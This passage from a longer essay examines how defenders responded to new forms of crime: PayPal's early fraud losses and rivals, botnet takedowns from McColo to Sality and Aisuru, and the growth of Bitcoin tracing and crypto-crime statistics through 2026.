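PayPal made a milder version of the claim to investors, writing that it believed several competitors had closed or cut back largely because of such fraud. American Banker's *Citi to Pull the Plug on c2it Next Month* offers some outside support, and suggests that belonging to a bank did not guarantee good fraud control. It reports that Bank One, another large American bank, entered the market early with eMoneyMail but found that fraud made the service too expensive to run.

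However, the claim that fraud destroyed PayPal's rivals doesn't fit the two main ones well. eBay bought out Wells Fargo's 35% of Billpoint in February 2002. *eBay Buys Back Billpoint Equity* (Cox, 2002) dates the purchase to the week after PayPal's flotation. eBay paid $43.5 million, which values the whole of Billpoint at about $124 million, a high valuation if fraud had already destroyed the company. Billpoint closed because eBay bought PayPal. The investment bank Merrill Lynch attributed c2it's end to PayPal's early success and dominance in auctions, and didn't mention fraud.

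Effective fraud control also came too late to explain PayPal's early lead. PayPal grew from 12,000 users at the start of 2000 to 2.2 million accounts by the end of June, and it was far ahead while its fraud was still getting worse.

### Free accounts, bonuses and network effects

PayPal was free at first, and it paid new users $5 to $10 for joining and the same amount for each friend they recruited. Billpoint charged sellers 2.5% to 3%. Janet Crane, Billpoint's chief executive, said of the bonuses, "You can't make money that way." She thought PayPal's advantage came from being free, not from being first, and predicted that fees would change the market.

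The prediction was soon tested when PayPal introduced fees for business users in June 2000 and began enforcing them in October. Billpoint received "floods of e-mail" from angry sellers, and for the rest of the year it charged nothing on purchases made with Visa cards. PayPal's spokesman said that fewer than 1% of its users left. Levchin says they stayed because they had nowhere else to go, but they could have switched to Billpoint.

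A better explanation is the network effect that Anderson described in software markets, in which a large user base attracts more users. A seller who left PayPal would have turned away buyers who already had accounts there. The product's design strengthened the effect, because anyone could send money to an email address, and a recipient without an account had to open one to collect it. By 2001 PayPal hardly needed the bonuses. It cut them from $2.71 per new account to 12 cents and still added 7.3 million accounts. The average fee for businesses also rose, from 2.1% of the payment in early 2001 to 3.1% a year later, with no noticeable fall in volume.

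Fees and a late start both hurt c2it. After three free months, it charged senders $2 per payment, according to American Banker's *Taken for a Ride in a P-to-P Test Drive*. PayPal charged senders nothing, and its average payment was about $45. The c2it service was also unreliable. The magazine's reporter sent $5 to her husband, and more than two weeks later he still hadn't heard about it. Citibank later dropped the fee to attract auction users, according to Finextra's *Citi bids for online auctions with free P2P payments*, but by then PayPal had millions of accounts.

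Another reason for c2it's failure, according to a Merrill Lynch analyst, was that PayPal had become the usual way for tiny merchants to accept cards, while transfers between friends merely replaced writing a cheque. This doesn't explain why PayPal beat Billpoint, which also handled card payments for small sellers and had eBay's own website to promote it. PayPal's main advantages over Billpoint were probably its head start, the free months and its freedom to serve people outside eBay.

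### Card networks and state regulators

Either MasterCard or Visa could have put PayPal out of business by cutting it off. In late 2000, when more than half of PayPal's volume came from cards, MasterCard indicated that it would do this unless PayPal changed some of its practices immediately. PayPal made the changes. Early in 2001 MasterCard fined it for excessive chargebacks in the second half of 2000. Visa also objected to several practices, and in January 2002 it fined PayPal $30,000 over three that remained, though it didn't threaten to end the service. Levchin recalled that fraud had at one point been high enough to give Visa the right to end it.

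PayPal's legal risk was harder to remove. More than 40 American states regulated firms that transmit money, mostly under laws older than online payments, and it was unclear which of those laws applied to PayPal. The company began asking regulators in May 2000, seven months after it opened. Regulators in nine states replied that it needed no licence. By March 2002 it had applied for licences in 18 jurisdictions and held three, from Oregon, West Virginia and Maryland.

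Some states thought PayPal was running an unlicensed bank, because customers could leave money in their accounts. New York's banking department wrote in July 2000 that this was "illegal banking" and that PayPal shouldn't offer it to New Yorkers, and repeated this in January 2001 and February 2002. PayPal disagreed and kept operating there, but it changed how it held customers' money. It first offered them a money market fund and later placed their balances in banks as their agent. Louisiana told PayPal in February 2002 to stop transmitting money for its residents, then six days later let it continue while officials considered the matter. As of March 2002, no state had fined PayPal.

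PayPal also processed payments for online casinos while warning investors that it could face prosecution if the casinos were illegal. It investigated the casinos' owners, charged them higher fees and typically held back 10% to 15% of their incoming payments against chargebacks. eBay refused to take this risk. A news report reproduced by PayPal (2002) says that gambling brought in nearly 8% of PayPal's revenue, and that eBay planned to end the gambling business after buying PayPal. American Banker's *6 times PayPal and eBay butted heads* says that PayPal, as a private company, could take risks that eBay, with public shareholders, could not.

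### Recklessness or earlier control?

PayPal's early handling of fraud was careless, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of recklessness because the founders hardly understood the risk they were accepting. The exception is that they ignored the warning about chargebacks. PayPal was more clearly reckless in New York, where it carried on after a regulator had objected in writing.

It is less clear that PayPal beat the banks because it took the legal risk. It had obtained only three state licences 29 months after opening, so it would probably have missed the market if it had waited for a licence from every state. Going ahead without them therefore let PayPal compete, but it gave no obvious advantage over Citibank, which already had a banking licence.

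Carelessness about fraud may have helped more directly. PayPal acknowledged "an inherent trade-off between customer convenience and security", and its quick sign-up attracted both sellers and thieves. Had it demanded more proof of identity in its first months, it might have grown more slowly and lost the early lead on which the network effect depended. That can't be tested, but PayPal's growth didn't slow when it later tightened control. It added 1.4 million accounts in the second quarter of 2000, before most of the controls existed, and 1.8 million in the last quarter, when the loss rate had halved.

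The argument that PayPal had to suffer the losses to learn is plausible but incomplete. PayPal could study many examples of fraud among its millions of payments, and a service with 70,000 users, as c2it had in mid-2001, would have seen far fewer. But some of the lessons were easy to copy. An analyst told American Banker that Citibank was using the same small test deposits as PayPal. Wells Fargo had long experience of card fraud and says it kept Billpoint's losses down without a comparable crisis. Good fraud control may have been necessary for PayPal to survive, but Billpoint seems to have had it too and still lost to PayPal.

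The founders' own theory also counts against recklessness as a strategy. If fraud wiped out other payment start-ups, then several careless firms failed for each one that got its losses under control in time, and people remember PayPal rather than the failures. PayPal also had $100 million to spend while it learned to control its losses. Its investors bore most of the cost, with net losses of about $283 million by the end of 2001. PayPal's defences also harmed some honest customers, because they included freezing accounts. In February 2002 users whose accounts it had restricted sued, claiming that it had unlawfully withheld their money.

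## Botnets and the defenders' response, 2003 to 2026

PayPal learned to control fraud because it bore the losses itself. The owner of a computer in a botnet, a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, seldom has such a reason to act. Most of the harm falls on other people, such as those who receive the botnet's spam or whose websites it knocks offline, and the owner may notice nothing. Botnets therefore help to show whether defenders were slow because they were careful or because they had no incentive to hurry.

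### How operators control a botnet and earn from it

In the simplest design, every infected machine, or bot, contacts a central server for commands. This is easy to run, but the operator loses control of the whole network if defenders take down the server.

Operators have found two main ways around this weakness. In one, each bot computes a new list of web addresses every day. The operator can compute the same list and needs to register only one address on it, while defenders have to block them all. This is a nearly pure case of the second step in Schneier's argument. The other way is a peer-to-peer network, in which the bots pass orders and updates to each other without a central server.

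Defenders who gain control of an address that the bots contact can point it to their own computer, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole records each bot that connects and sends it no commands, but doesn't remove the infection.

*Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) lists four sources of income: money stolen from bank accounts, false clicks on paid advertisements, spam sent for customers, and paid attacks. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many bots send traffic to one target until it stops responding. Websites known as booters sell such attacks to people with no technical skill, including online gamers who want to disconnect an opponent.

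Running these services is dull work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters and on years of posts from criminal forums. The interviewees spent most of their time on upkeep, such as renting and configuring servers, finding a new host when the old one banned them, and answering customers who couldn't work the website. Competent server managers were scarce, and a booter could quickly lose its customers when its manager quit.

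### McColo and the decline of spam

In 2008 several of the largest spam botnets kept their control servers at McColo, a hosting firm in San Jose, California. The journalist Brian Krebs, then at the Washington Post, showed McColo's two main internet suppliers what security researchers had found there. On 11 November the suppliers disconnected McColo, without needing a court order or new technology, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately.

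According to Google's measurements, spam had returned to its old level by late March 2009, a little over four months later. One of the botnets, Srizbi, had generated fallback addresses. The security company FireEye registered those addresses itself for about two weeks but stopped because of the cost, and Srizbi's operators then recovered their bots.

Over a longer period, spam's share of email did fall. The security company Symantec classed about 89% of email as spam in 2010 and 53% in 2015, and its competitor Kaspersky put the share at 47% in 2024. The companies see different mail, and the share can also fall because people send more ordinary email, so these figures show the direction of the change better than its size.

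Even at its height, spam cost far more to stop than it earned its senders. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues estimate that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Measured by criminal income, the spammers had gained little ground. Email companies and their customers bore most of the cost by paying for filters.

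### Conficker: a quick response and a slow clean-up

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. When it appeared in November 2008, Microsoft had already released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. A second version of the worm also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes the contest that followed. Conficker's bots looked for updates at 250 generated web addresses a day. In late January 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that register web addresses formed a working group to seize or block all of these addresses, and they mostly succeeded. But in March two small errors by the group let the operators update some of the bots. The new version generated 50,000 addresses a day and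 could also spread updates peer to peer.

In April the operators used these bots to sell fake antivirus software at $50 to $100 a copy. Nearly a million people bought it, and the police later put the fraud at $72 million. Arrests followed in 2011.

Defenders cut off most of the botnet within a few months, and its operators eventually abandoned it. But nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and the working group said clean-up was its greatest failure.

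Asghari and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, studied whether national clean-up centres had helped. These centres collect data on infected machines and pass it to internet providers, who warn their customers. A website, and sometimes a call centre, then helps people remove the infection. Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all had such centres by late 2011.

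Conficker suited the question because its operators had abandoned it. Infections in most botnets can fall simply because the criminals change their plans, but Conficker infections fell mostly because people cleaned or replaced their computers. The researchers used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries.

They first had to avoid counting one machine many times. A typical German connection received a new internet address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months, so a weekly count of addresses would have made Germany look much worse than it was. The researchers counted addresses per hour instead, and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country:

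- before the peak, bots(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- after the peak, bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

In the first part, K is the level at which growth would stop, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint of growth. In the second, H is the height of the peak, t_P is its date and γ is the rate of decline per week. The median γ was 0.009, so the number of bots fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, in a year. At that rate, an infection takes almost 18 months to halve.

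Countries with a national centre did not clean up visibly faster than the others. The difference had a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the centres had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 54% of the time.

This is stronger evidence against a large benefit than a small one, because with so few centres to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Germany's centre also didn't open until 2010, and its staff told the researchers that much of the German response to Conficker had come earlier. In the Netherlands, consumer internet providers' share of the country's Conficker bots fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, because clean-up went faster on their networks than elsewhere. Some clean-up effort was working there, but it may not have been the national scheme, since the two largest Dutch providers had begun their own programmes.

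Software piracy and a country's general level of computer development explained the severity of the infection much better. Together they accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections, after the researchers adjusted for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, other things being equal. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often switch off updates because they fear an update will disable the copy, and this also switches off automatic repair.

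In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. The remaining victims apparently replaced their computers later than most people, and were probably hard to reach by any method.

Finland has had consistently low infection rates. Its national computer emergency team, telecoms regulator and main internet providers have worked together since 2005, three years before Conficker, to notify infected users and clean up their machines. Asghari and colleagues credit this persistence for the low rates, although a rich country would probably have had fairly few infections anyway.

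### Sality: 23 years without a central server

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that spread when people copied infected files, and later became a peer-to-peer botnet, with no central server for defenders to seize. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it infected more than 11 million devices in total, and that Europol, the European Union's police agency, traced the work that ended it back to 2017.

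The security company CrowdStrike and authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted the Sality botnet on 31 August 2026. Each bot kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that relayed messages. CrowdStrike had studied the program closely enough to insert false entries into these lists, so the bots lost contact with each other and with the operator. The authorities seized web addresses from which the bots could otherwise have fetched new software. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that the operation isolated more than 15,000 computers. The police announced no arrests, and nobody has publicly named the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Russian region of Bashkortostan.

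Sality's 23-year run is a dreadful result for the defenders, but the sums involved appear to have been small. For about eight years it had mainly distributed a program that replaced any cryptocurrency address a victim copied with the criminal's own, so that the victim paid the wrong person. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000, or roughly $19,000 a year, which it thought was enough to support one criminal with low costs. The estimate is a minimum, and the operator may have had other income. But if the botnet only ever supported one person, it would have been a low priority for any police force, which may partly explain why it lasted so long.

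It is too early to tell whether the operator will come back. CrowdStrike calls the old network irrecoverable, but someone could still build another.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf: did the takedown reduce attacks?

Newer botnets often run on cheap connected devices that their owners hardly think of as computers. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the control systems of the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The four had infected more than three million routers, webcams and similar devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Aisuru had emerged in 2024, so the response took under two years, far less time than the response to Sality.

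The police had more reason to hurry. *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (Tsvetkova, 2026) reports that the botnets' targets included websites of the US Department of Defense, whose own investigators carried out the seizures. *US-led raid disrupts record DDoS botnets worldwide* (Tarre, 2026) puts the largest attacks at about 30 terabits per second, as much traffic as 30,000 fast home connections could carry at one gigabit per second each.

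What happened to attack volumes afterwards depends on whose figures one uses:

- CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported in June that the takedown had not improved matters in Russia.
- In September, Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, described fewer but more intense attacks. Police action had had an effect, but attackers were using very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers.
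- Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks (those that flood a connection and not a particular web page) from July to September, according to Divya (2026), in *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports*. Cloudflare's count for the whole of 2025 was 34.4 million, or 8.6 million a quarter.

It is hard to say whether attacks became more or less frequent, because most such figures come from companies that sell protection, each company sees only its own customers, and one large campaign may count as a single attack or as thousands. But none of the three accounts suggests that the takedown brought lasting relief. Police also kept pursuing the sellers. In September the FBI seized web addresses belonging to NightmareStresser, a booter that customers had used for hundreds of thousands of attacks, as Markovic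 (2026) reports in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*.

### How a cybercrime grows and stops growing

Takedowns have mixed results, so something else must help limit what botnets earn. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) propose treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs who face the problems of any technology start-up. Botnets illustrate each of the six parts of their account.

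1. **Infrastructure that makes the crime possible.** A botnet needs a large supply of insecure machines that are online for much of the day, and its operator needs a way to get paid.
2. **Barriers to entry.** Zeus, a program for robbing bank accounts that appeared in 2007, at first cost several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers had to adapt it to each bank and infect victims themselves.
3. **Ways to scale up.** Someone later leaked the Zeus source code, which made selling copies pointless. As Collier and colleagues explain, its sellers began to configure and maintain it for a monthly fee, so customers no longer needed the skill.
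4. **Bottlenecks.** More customers mean more servers to maintain and more complaints to answer, and few people are willing and able to do this work.
5. **Reasons why defenders are ineffective.** With Conficker, the people best placed to clean up a machine were often not the ones it harmed.
6. **Limits to growth.** Conficker's growth ended when it had infected nearly all the machines that were open to it. In most countries this happened around the end of 2010, before the arrests.

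Unlike an ordinary start-up, a criminal gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". PayPal could spend investors' money while it learned to control fraud, but a botnet operator who loses $5 million has no investors to cover the loss.

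Criminals also do little research. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, argue that criminals very rarely invent new types of attack. Academics and security professionals find and publish most new types, while governments find others and keep them secret. Criminals mostly reuse what is already public. For example, the kits they use to build fake login pages had barely changed in 15 years.

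Victims often describe the attacks on them as sophisticated. After the British internet provider TalkTalk lost customer data in 2015, it blamed very smart criminals and increasingly sophisticated attacks. The attackers included teenagers using a method that dated from before they were born, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic precautions. Collier and Clayton point out that almost everyone involved gains from the word "sophisticated", because it excuses the victim, flatters the criminal, and helps security companies sell products.

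This affects Schneier's first step, because criminals may adopt a new tool before the police do but are usually not the first to have it. They often wait until someone has made it cheap and simple, and many new attacks never become practical enough for them to use at scale. They move faster when a flaw is widespread and easy to exploit. After researchers disclosed Heartbleed in 2014 and a flaw in the logging program Log4j in 2021, attackers were breaking into large numbers of systems within hours.

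Not all cybercriminals are poor and uninventive. Lusthaus (2025) notes that many belong to organised groups that resemble firms, such as the two ransomware gangs behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya. Such groups may have enough profit to invest. But Collier and Clayton regard ransomware's shift from targeting individuals to targeting companies as more a change of business model than a technical advance.

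### Why damage levelled off while infections remained

Collier and Clayton judged that by 2022 cybercrime had largely stabilised after decades of growth, at around half of all crime committed for gain. The underlying weaknesses had hardly changed in ten years, so better security can't be the main explanation.

The number of infected machines is a poor measure of the ground that defenders have lost, because an infected machine is worth something to criminals only if they can reach it, have a use for it, and can collect the money. Defenders can interfere at any of these points without cleaning the machine. The Conficker sinkhole left nearly a million computers infected but unable to receive orders. Spam filters leave the bots running but hide most of what they send. The cost of upkeep and the shortage of profitable victims, which Herley described, limit what criminals can earn from the rest.

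The levelling off isn't universal, though. Attacks of 30 terabits per second came years after Collier and Clayton wrote, and a DDoS operator doesn't need to find profitable victims, because customers choose the targets. The machines still infected are also a continuing risk, because a computer left unrepaired after one infection is open to others. GameoverZeus, a newer botnet that was still a serious threat in 2014, shared about 15% of its internet addresses with Conficker over six weeks, or 6% when Asghari and colleagues matched the lists day by day.

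### Were the defenders cautious, or unpaid?

The defenders were mostly unpaid. An internet provider that cleans up its customers' machines pays for the warnings and support calls, while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers ignored Conficker because the working group had already neutralised it. FireEye gave up the Srizbi addresses because it was paying to protect people who weren't its customers.

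More money would not have solved everything. Two North American providers told the Delft researchers that they had warned customers about Conficker, but some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Both providers still had relatively low infection peaks.

Coordination also slowed the defenders. *Botnet business models, takedown attempts, and the darkweb market* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 28 notable takedowns from 2008 to 2021 and found that they required both technical and legal work, often by many organisations in different countries. This is the same kind of delay as in Schneier's example of a town buying its first police car.

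Defenders were also truly cautious about the step that might have helped most, which was ordering a botnet to delete itself. Defenders who control a botnet can sometimes do this. In 2008 researchers at the security company TippingPoint took over part of a botnet called Kraken and could have given the order. The company decided against it, partly because the command might crash a computer on which somebody's life depended, and the machines stayed infected. Defenders didn't have this option with Conficker, because its bots accepted only files signed with the operators' private key.

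Police eventually took the risk that TippingPoint had refused. They seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet that spread other criminals' malware, and sent its bots a file that removed the infection on 25 April 2021.

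## Criminal use of Bitcoin and the growth of tracing, 2011 to 2026

Collecting the ransom used to be the hardest part of a kidnapping. Police could follow the suitcase of cash or hide a radio transmitter in it, Anderson told the New York Times in June 2021, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Bitcoin, a digital currency that began running in January 2009, removed the need to hand over cash. Anderson said extortionists could now have seven- or eight-figure sums delivered instantly to Russia or North Korea. But Bitcoin also keeps a permanent public record of every payment, and investigators gradually learned to trace payments with it.

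### What the ledger records

Bitcoin's accounts are kept on many computers instead of at a bank. Each holds a copy of a shared ledger, the blockchain, which lists the sending and receiving addresses, amount and time of every payment. An address works like an account number. Anyone can pay into it, but paying out requires its private key, a kind of password. The ledger contains no names, and users can create as many addresses as they like without identifying themselves, so early users had some reason to think Bitcoin was anonymous. Its inventor, who went by the name Satoshi Nakamoto, encouraged them. *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (2022) quotes Nakamoto's promise, in the first email about the design, that "participants can be anonymous". Nakamoto was more careful in the paper that came with the email, admitting that a payment from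 several addresses at once reveals that they have the same owner.

### Silk Road and ransomware

Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs that opened in 2011, was the first well-known criminal business to depend on Bitcoin. Its customers reached it through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from by passing it through several relays. A buyer paid bitcoins into an address belonging to the market, which held them until the seller had sent the goods, usually by ordinary mail. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) write in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin* that Bitcoin did for these markets what PayPal had done for eBay.

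The FBI shut Silk Road on 2 October 2013, less than three years after it opened, and seized bitcoins from the market and from Ross Ulbricht, who ran it. New markets soon replaced it, and by 2017 one of them, AlphaBay, listed more than 350,000 items. Customers also risked theft by the operators, who at Sheep Marketplace in 2013 and Evolution in 2015 closed the sites and kept the money they were holding.

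The other main criminal use of Bitcoin was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. CryptoLocker, an early example that accepted bitcoins, appeared in September 2013, just before Silk Road closed.

### How investigators group addresses

The basic method uses the weakness that Nakamoto had admitted. Suppose a drug dealer has received 0.3 bitcoins at address A, 0.5 at B and 0.4 at C. The payment into A came from a police officer posing as a customer. (The example ignores transaction fees.)

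1. The dealer pays a supplier 0.7 bitcoins. No single address holds enough, so the dealer's software combines A and B. Spending from both takes both private keys, so an investigator concludes that A and B have the same owner.
2. A and B held 0.8 bitcoins between them, and the software sends the remaining 0.1 to a new address, D, as change. The ledger shows two payments, of 0.7 and 0.1, without saying which is the change. But a purchase costing 0.1 would not have required both A and B. The 0.1 is therefore probably the change, and D probably belongs to the dealer too.
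3. Later the dealer sends 0.5 bitcoins from C and D together to an exchange, a business that swaps bitcoins for ordinary money. This adds C to the group.
4. If the exchange has checked its customer's identity, police can demand the name.

Investigators identify a person only in the last step. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) explains that addresses typically contain no personal information, so investigators have to connect a group of them to something outside the ledger.

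The method makes mistakes. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026) describes both rules as probabilistic. In a CoinJoin, several people deliberately combine their payments into one, so the first rule would treat strangers as a single owner. The rule about change can also merge strangers, so Foley and colleagues left it out, preferring to miss some connections. A criminal can avoid the first rule by never spending from two addresses at once, but has to remember to do this every time.

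### Silk Road in court and the Colonial Pipeline ransom

Investigators identified Ulbricht without tracing bitcoins, partly through old forum posts connected to his email address, and agents seized his laptop while he was logged in. The ledger became useful at his trial in January 2015, where his lawyers said that he had started Silk Road but soon handed it to others. A former FBI agent, Ilhwan Yum, testified that about 700,000 bitcoins had moved from the market's servers to wallets on Ulbricht's laptop in the year to August 2013. They were worth $13.4 million at the time. The tracing was fairly easy because the government had already seized both the servers and the laptop.

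In May 2021 Russian hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries fuel from Texas to New York, and the company paid them 75 bitcoins, worth more than $4 million. The FBI traced the money through several addresses to one whose private key it had, though it didn't say how it got the key. On 7 June, a month after the payment, the Department of Justice announced that the FBI had recovered 63.7 bitcoins. That was 85% of the coins, but they were worth only about $2.3 million because the price of Bitcoin had fallen.

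An investigator anywhere can follow money on a public ledger with the right software, but taking it back requires a private key or the help of a business that holds the coins. The NZ Herald article reported that few agencies outside the FBI could afford to hack into criminals' accounts.

### How long the police took

Effective tracing first appeared in research in 2013 and in court in 2015. Foley and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Meiklejohn and others that described how to follow stolen bitcoins to an exchange, where the authorities could demand the customer's name. Yum testified in 2015, about four years after Silk Road opened.

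2021 is a reasonable date for when tracing became routine at national agencies, though no single event marks the change. By then, specialist companies were selling databases that matched addresses to known businesses and criminals. By 2025, governments were routinely publishing addresses in their sanctions. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) counts 21 sets of crypto-related sanctions that year from the European Union, Britain and the United States, 16 of which named specific addresses.

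On these dates the gap was about ten years, which fits Schneier's "most of a decade" better than the carding forums did. Anderson thought police had needed about 50 years to catch up with criminals who used cars. The delay over Bitcoin looks like slowness rather than caution. Somebody had to invent the methods, build the databases and train investigators, and there is little sign that police held back because they feared harming anyone.

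Starting early also exposed these criminals to an unusual risk, because Bitcoin's ledger keeps a permanent record of transactions. Bank robbers who escaped in motorcars left no comparable record for police to examine years later. In November 2021 US agents seized more than 50,000 bitcoins from James Zhong, who had stolen them from Silk Road in 2012.

### How much of Bitcoin's use was criminal?

Foley and colleagues attribute 46% of Bitcoin transactions to illegal activity, but Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, find that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together make up less than 3% of volume.

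| | Foley and colleagues | Makarov and Schoar |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2009 to April 2017 | January 2015 to May 2021 |
| Starting point | Users whose bitcoins police had seized, plus a few other sources | 1,043 identified entities, including 151 darknet markets and illegal services |
| Unidentified users | Legal or illegal, judged by trading partners and behaviour | Not counted as illegal |
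| Trading through exchanges | Excluded | Included |
| Illegal share of value | 23% | Under 3%, including gambling |

Foley and colleagues used two methods to find other criminals, starting from the known ones. In one, they divided the whole network into two communities according to who traded with whom. In the other, they looked for habits that distinguished the known criminals, such as making many small payments or using services that disguise where coins came from.

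Part of the difference arises because the two figures measure different things. Foley and colleagues' 46% is a share of the number of transactions. Their figure is 23% by value, which is what Makarov and Schoar measure, because criminals make smaller payments than other users.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the exchanges. Foley and colleagues were measuring the illegal share of trade in goods and services, so they removed the exchanges' transactions. Makarov and Schoar found that about 80% of real volume was related to exchanges and trading desks. Without that 80%, their 3% becomes 15% (3 ÷ 20) of what is left. This is much closer to 23%, though it is only a rough ceiling because the 3% includes gambling and the two studies cover different years.

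The studies also differ in how they treat addresses used only to hide a trail. Suppose a dealer receives $1,000 for drugs and passes it through nine new addresses. The ledger shows ten transfers of $1,000 for one sale. Makarov and Schoar trace such chains back to their source and count the money once. They argue that Foley and colleagues' method counts the intermediate addresses as additional criminals, and so overstates the value of illegal trade.

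This objection is persuasive because the earlier study's dollar estimate is hard to believe. The study puts illegal activity involving Bitcoin at $76 billion a year, about three quarters of what Americans spent on illegal drugs in 2010, according to an estimate it cites. The $76 billion covers more than drugs and more than one country, but most drug dealing still took place offline.

However, Makarov and Schoar's count is almost certainly too low, because it includes only identified criminals. They found $1.6 billion flowing to darknet markets and services in 2020, $550 million to scams and just $16 million to ransomware. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline alone paid a ransom equal to more than a quarter of the 2020 ransomware figure.

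The shares are also weak evidence of whether the police were gaining ground. Foley and colleagues found that the illegal share had been falling since 2016, partly because so many speculators had arrived, even though the amount of illegal activity kept rising.

### Illicit flows and ransom payments in 2025 and 2026

The most recent totals cover all the main cryptocurrencies, not just Bitcoin, and come from companies that sell tracing software to police forces, banks and exchanges. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) says that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, up 162% from 2024. TRM Labs puts the figure at $158 billion, or 1.2% of the activity it could attribute, down from 2.4% in 2023.

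The agreement offers limited reassurance because the companies' estimates for particular kinds of crime can differ widely. For Chinese-language money-laundering networks in 2025, Chainalysis estimates $16.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), while TRM Labs estimates more than $100 billion. The totals also change as the companies identify more addresses. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Transparency International U.S. (2026) sensibly advises treating such figures as "directional rather than definitive".

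TRM Labs attributes $93 billion of its 2025 total to sanctioned entities and countries, including $72 billion to A7A5, a Russian token tied to the rouble. Theft and drug dealing were not the main cause of the jump that year, and some of the $93 billion was ordinary business in a country under sanctions. Without the sanctions category, the total would be $65 billion.

Ransom payments are a better measure of criminal income, and they have been falling. Chainalysis puts them at about $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, although the number of attacks criminals claimed rose by about 50%, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low, according to TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks*. But the median payment rose by 368% (Bashir, 2026).

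There is no comparable total for 2026 yet. Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) cites figures from the security company Bitdefender, in which criminals claimed 4,641 attacks in the first half of the year, 6% more than a year earlier. Criminals have reason to exaggerate these claims. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of the cases it handled from July to September ended without a payment. The median payment was $400,000.

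Tracing probably explains only a little of the fall. Coveware attributes it to more victims being able to restore their own systems. Many criminals have therefore stopped encrypting files and threaten to publish stolen data instead, but a promise to delete the data is worth little when nobody can check it. Leaked messages from one gang named several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

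### From Bitcoin to stablecoins

Foley and colleagues expected criminals to move to currencies designed to defeat tracing. Monero hides the sender's key among a group of others, and Zcash can conceal the sender, the recipient and the amount. But in early 2017, the operator of one darknet market said 98% of its transactions were still in bitcoin.

Bitcoin remained criminals' favourite until 2021, according to Chainalysis, but most of the illicit money Chainalysis can see has since moved to stablecoins. These are tokens whose issuer aims to keep their value equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Stablecoins made up 63% of illicit volume in the 2025 report and 84% for 2025 itself, according to crypto.news. Criminals probably switched for the same reasons as everyone else, such as a steady price, rather than to escape the police. The main stablecoins also run on public ledgers,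 and their issuers can freeze them, which nobody can do to a bitcoin. The true share of untraceable coins could be higher than these figures suggest, though, because TRM Labs' total covers transfers on five blockchains, which don't include Monero's.

The largest cryptocurrency theft in history shows that defenders can now react within an hour but still can't freeze everything that is stolen. At about 4:20 p.m. New York time on 29 October 2026, thieves began taking $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, more than twice what TRM Labs counted in all the hacks of 2025. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), published the next day, attributes the theft to a North Korean group. The thieves hurried to exchange $325 million in stablecoins for ether, which no issuer can freeze, and got only $285 million worth. By 5:14 p.m., issuers had started freezing the rest of the stablecoins.

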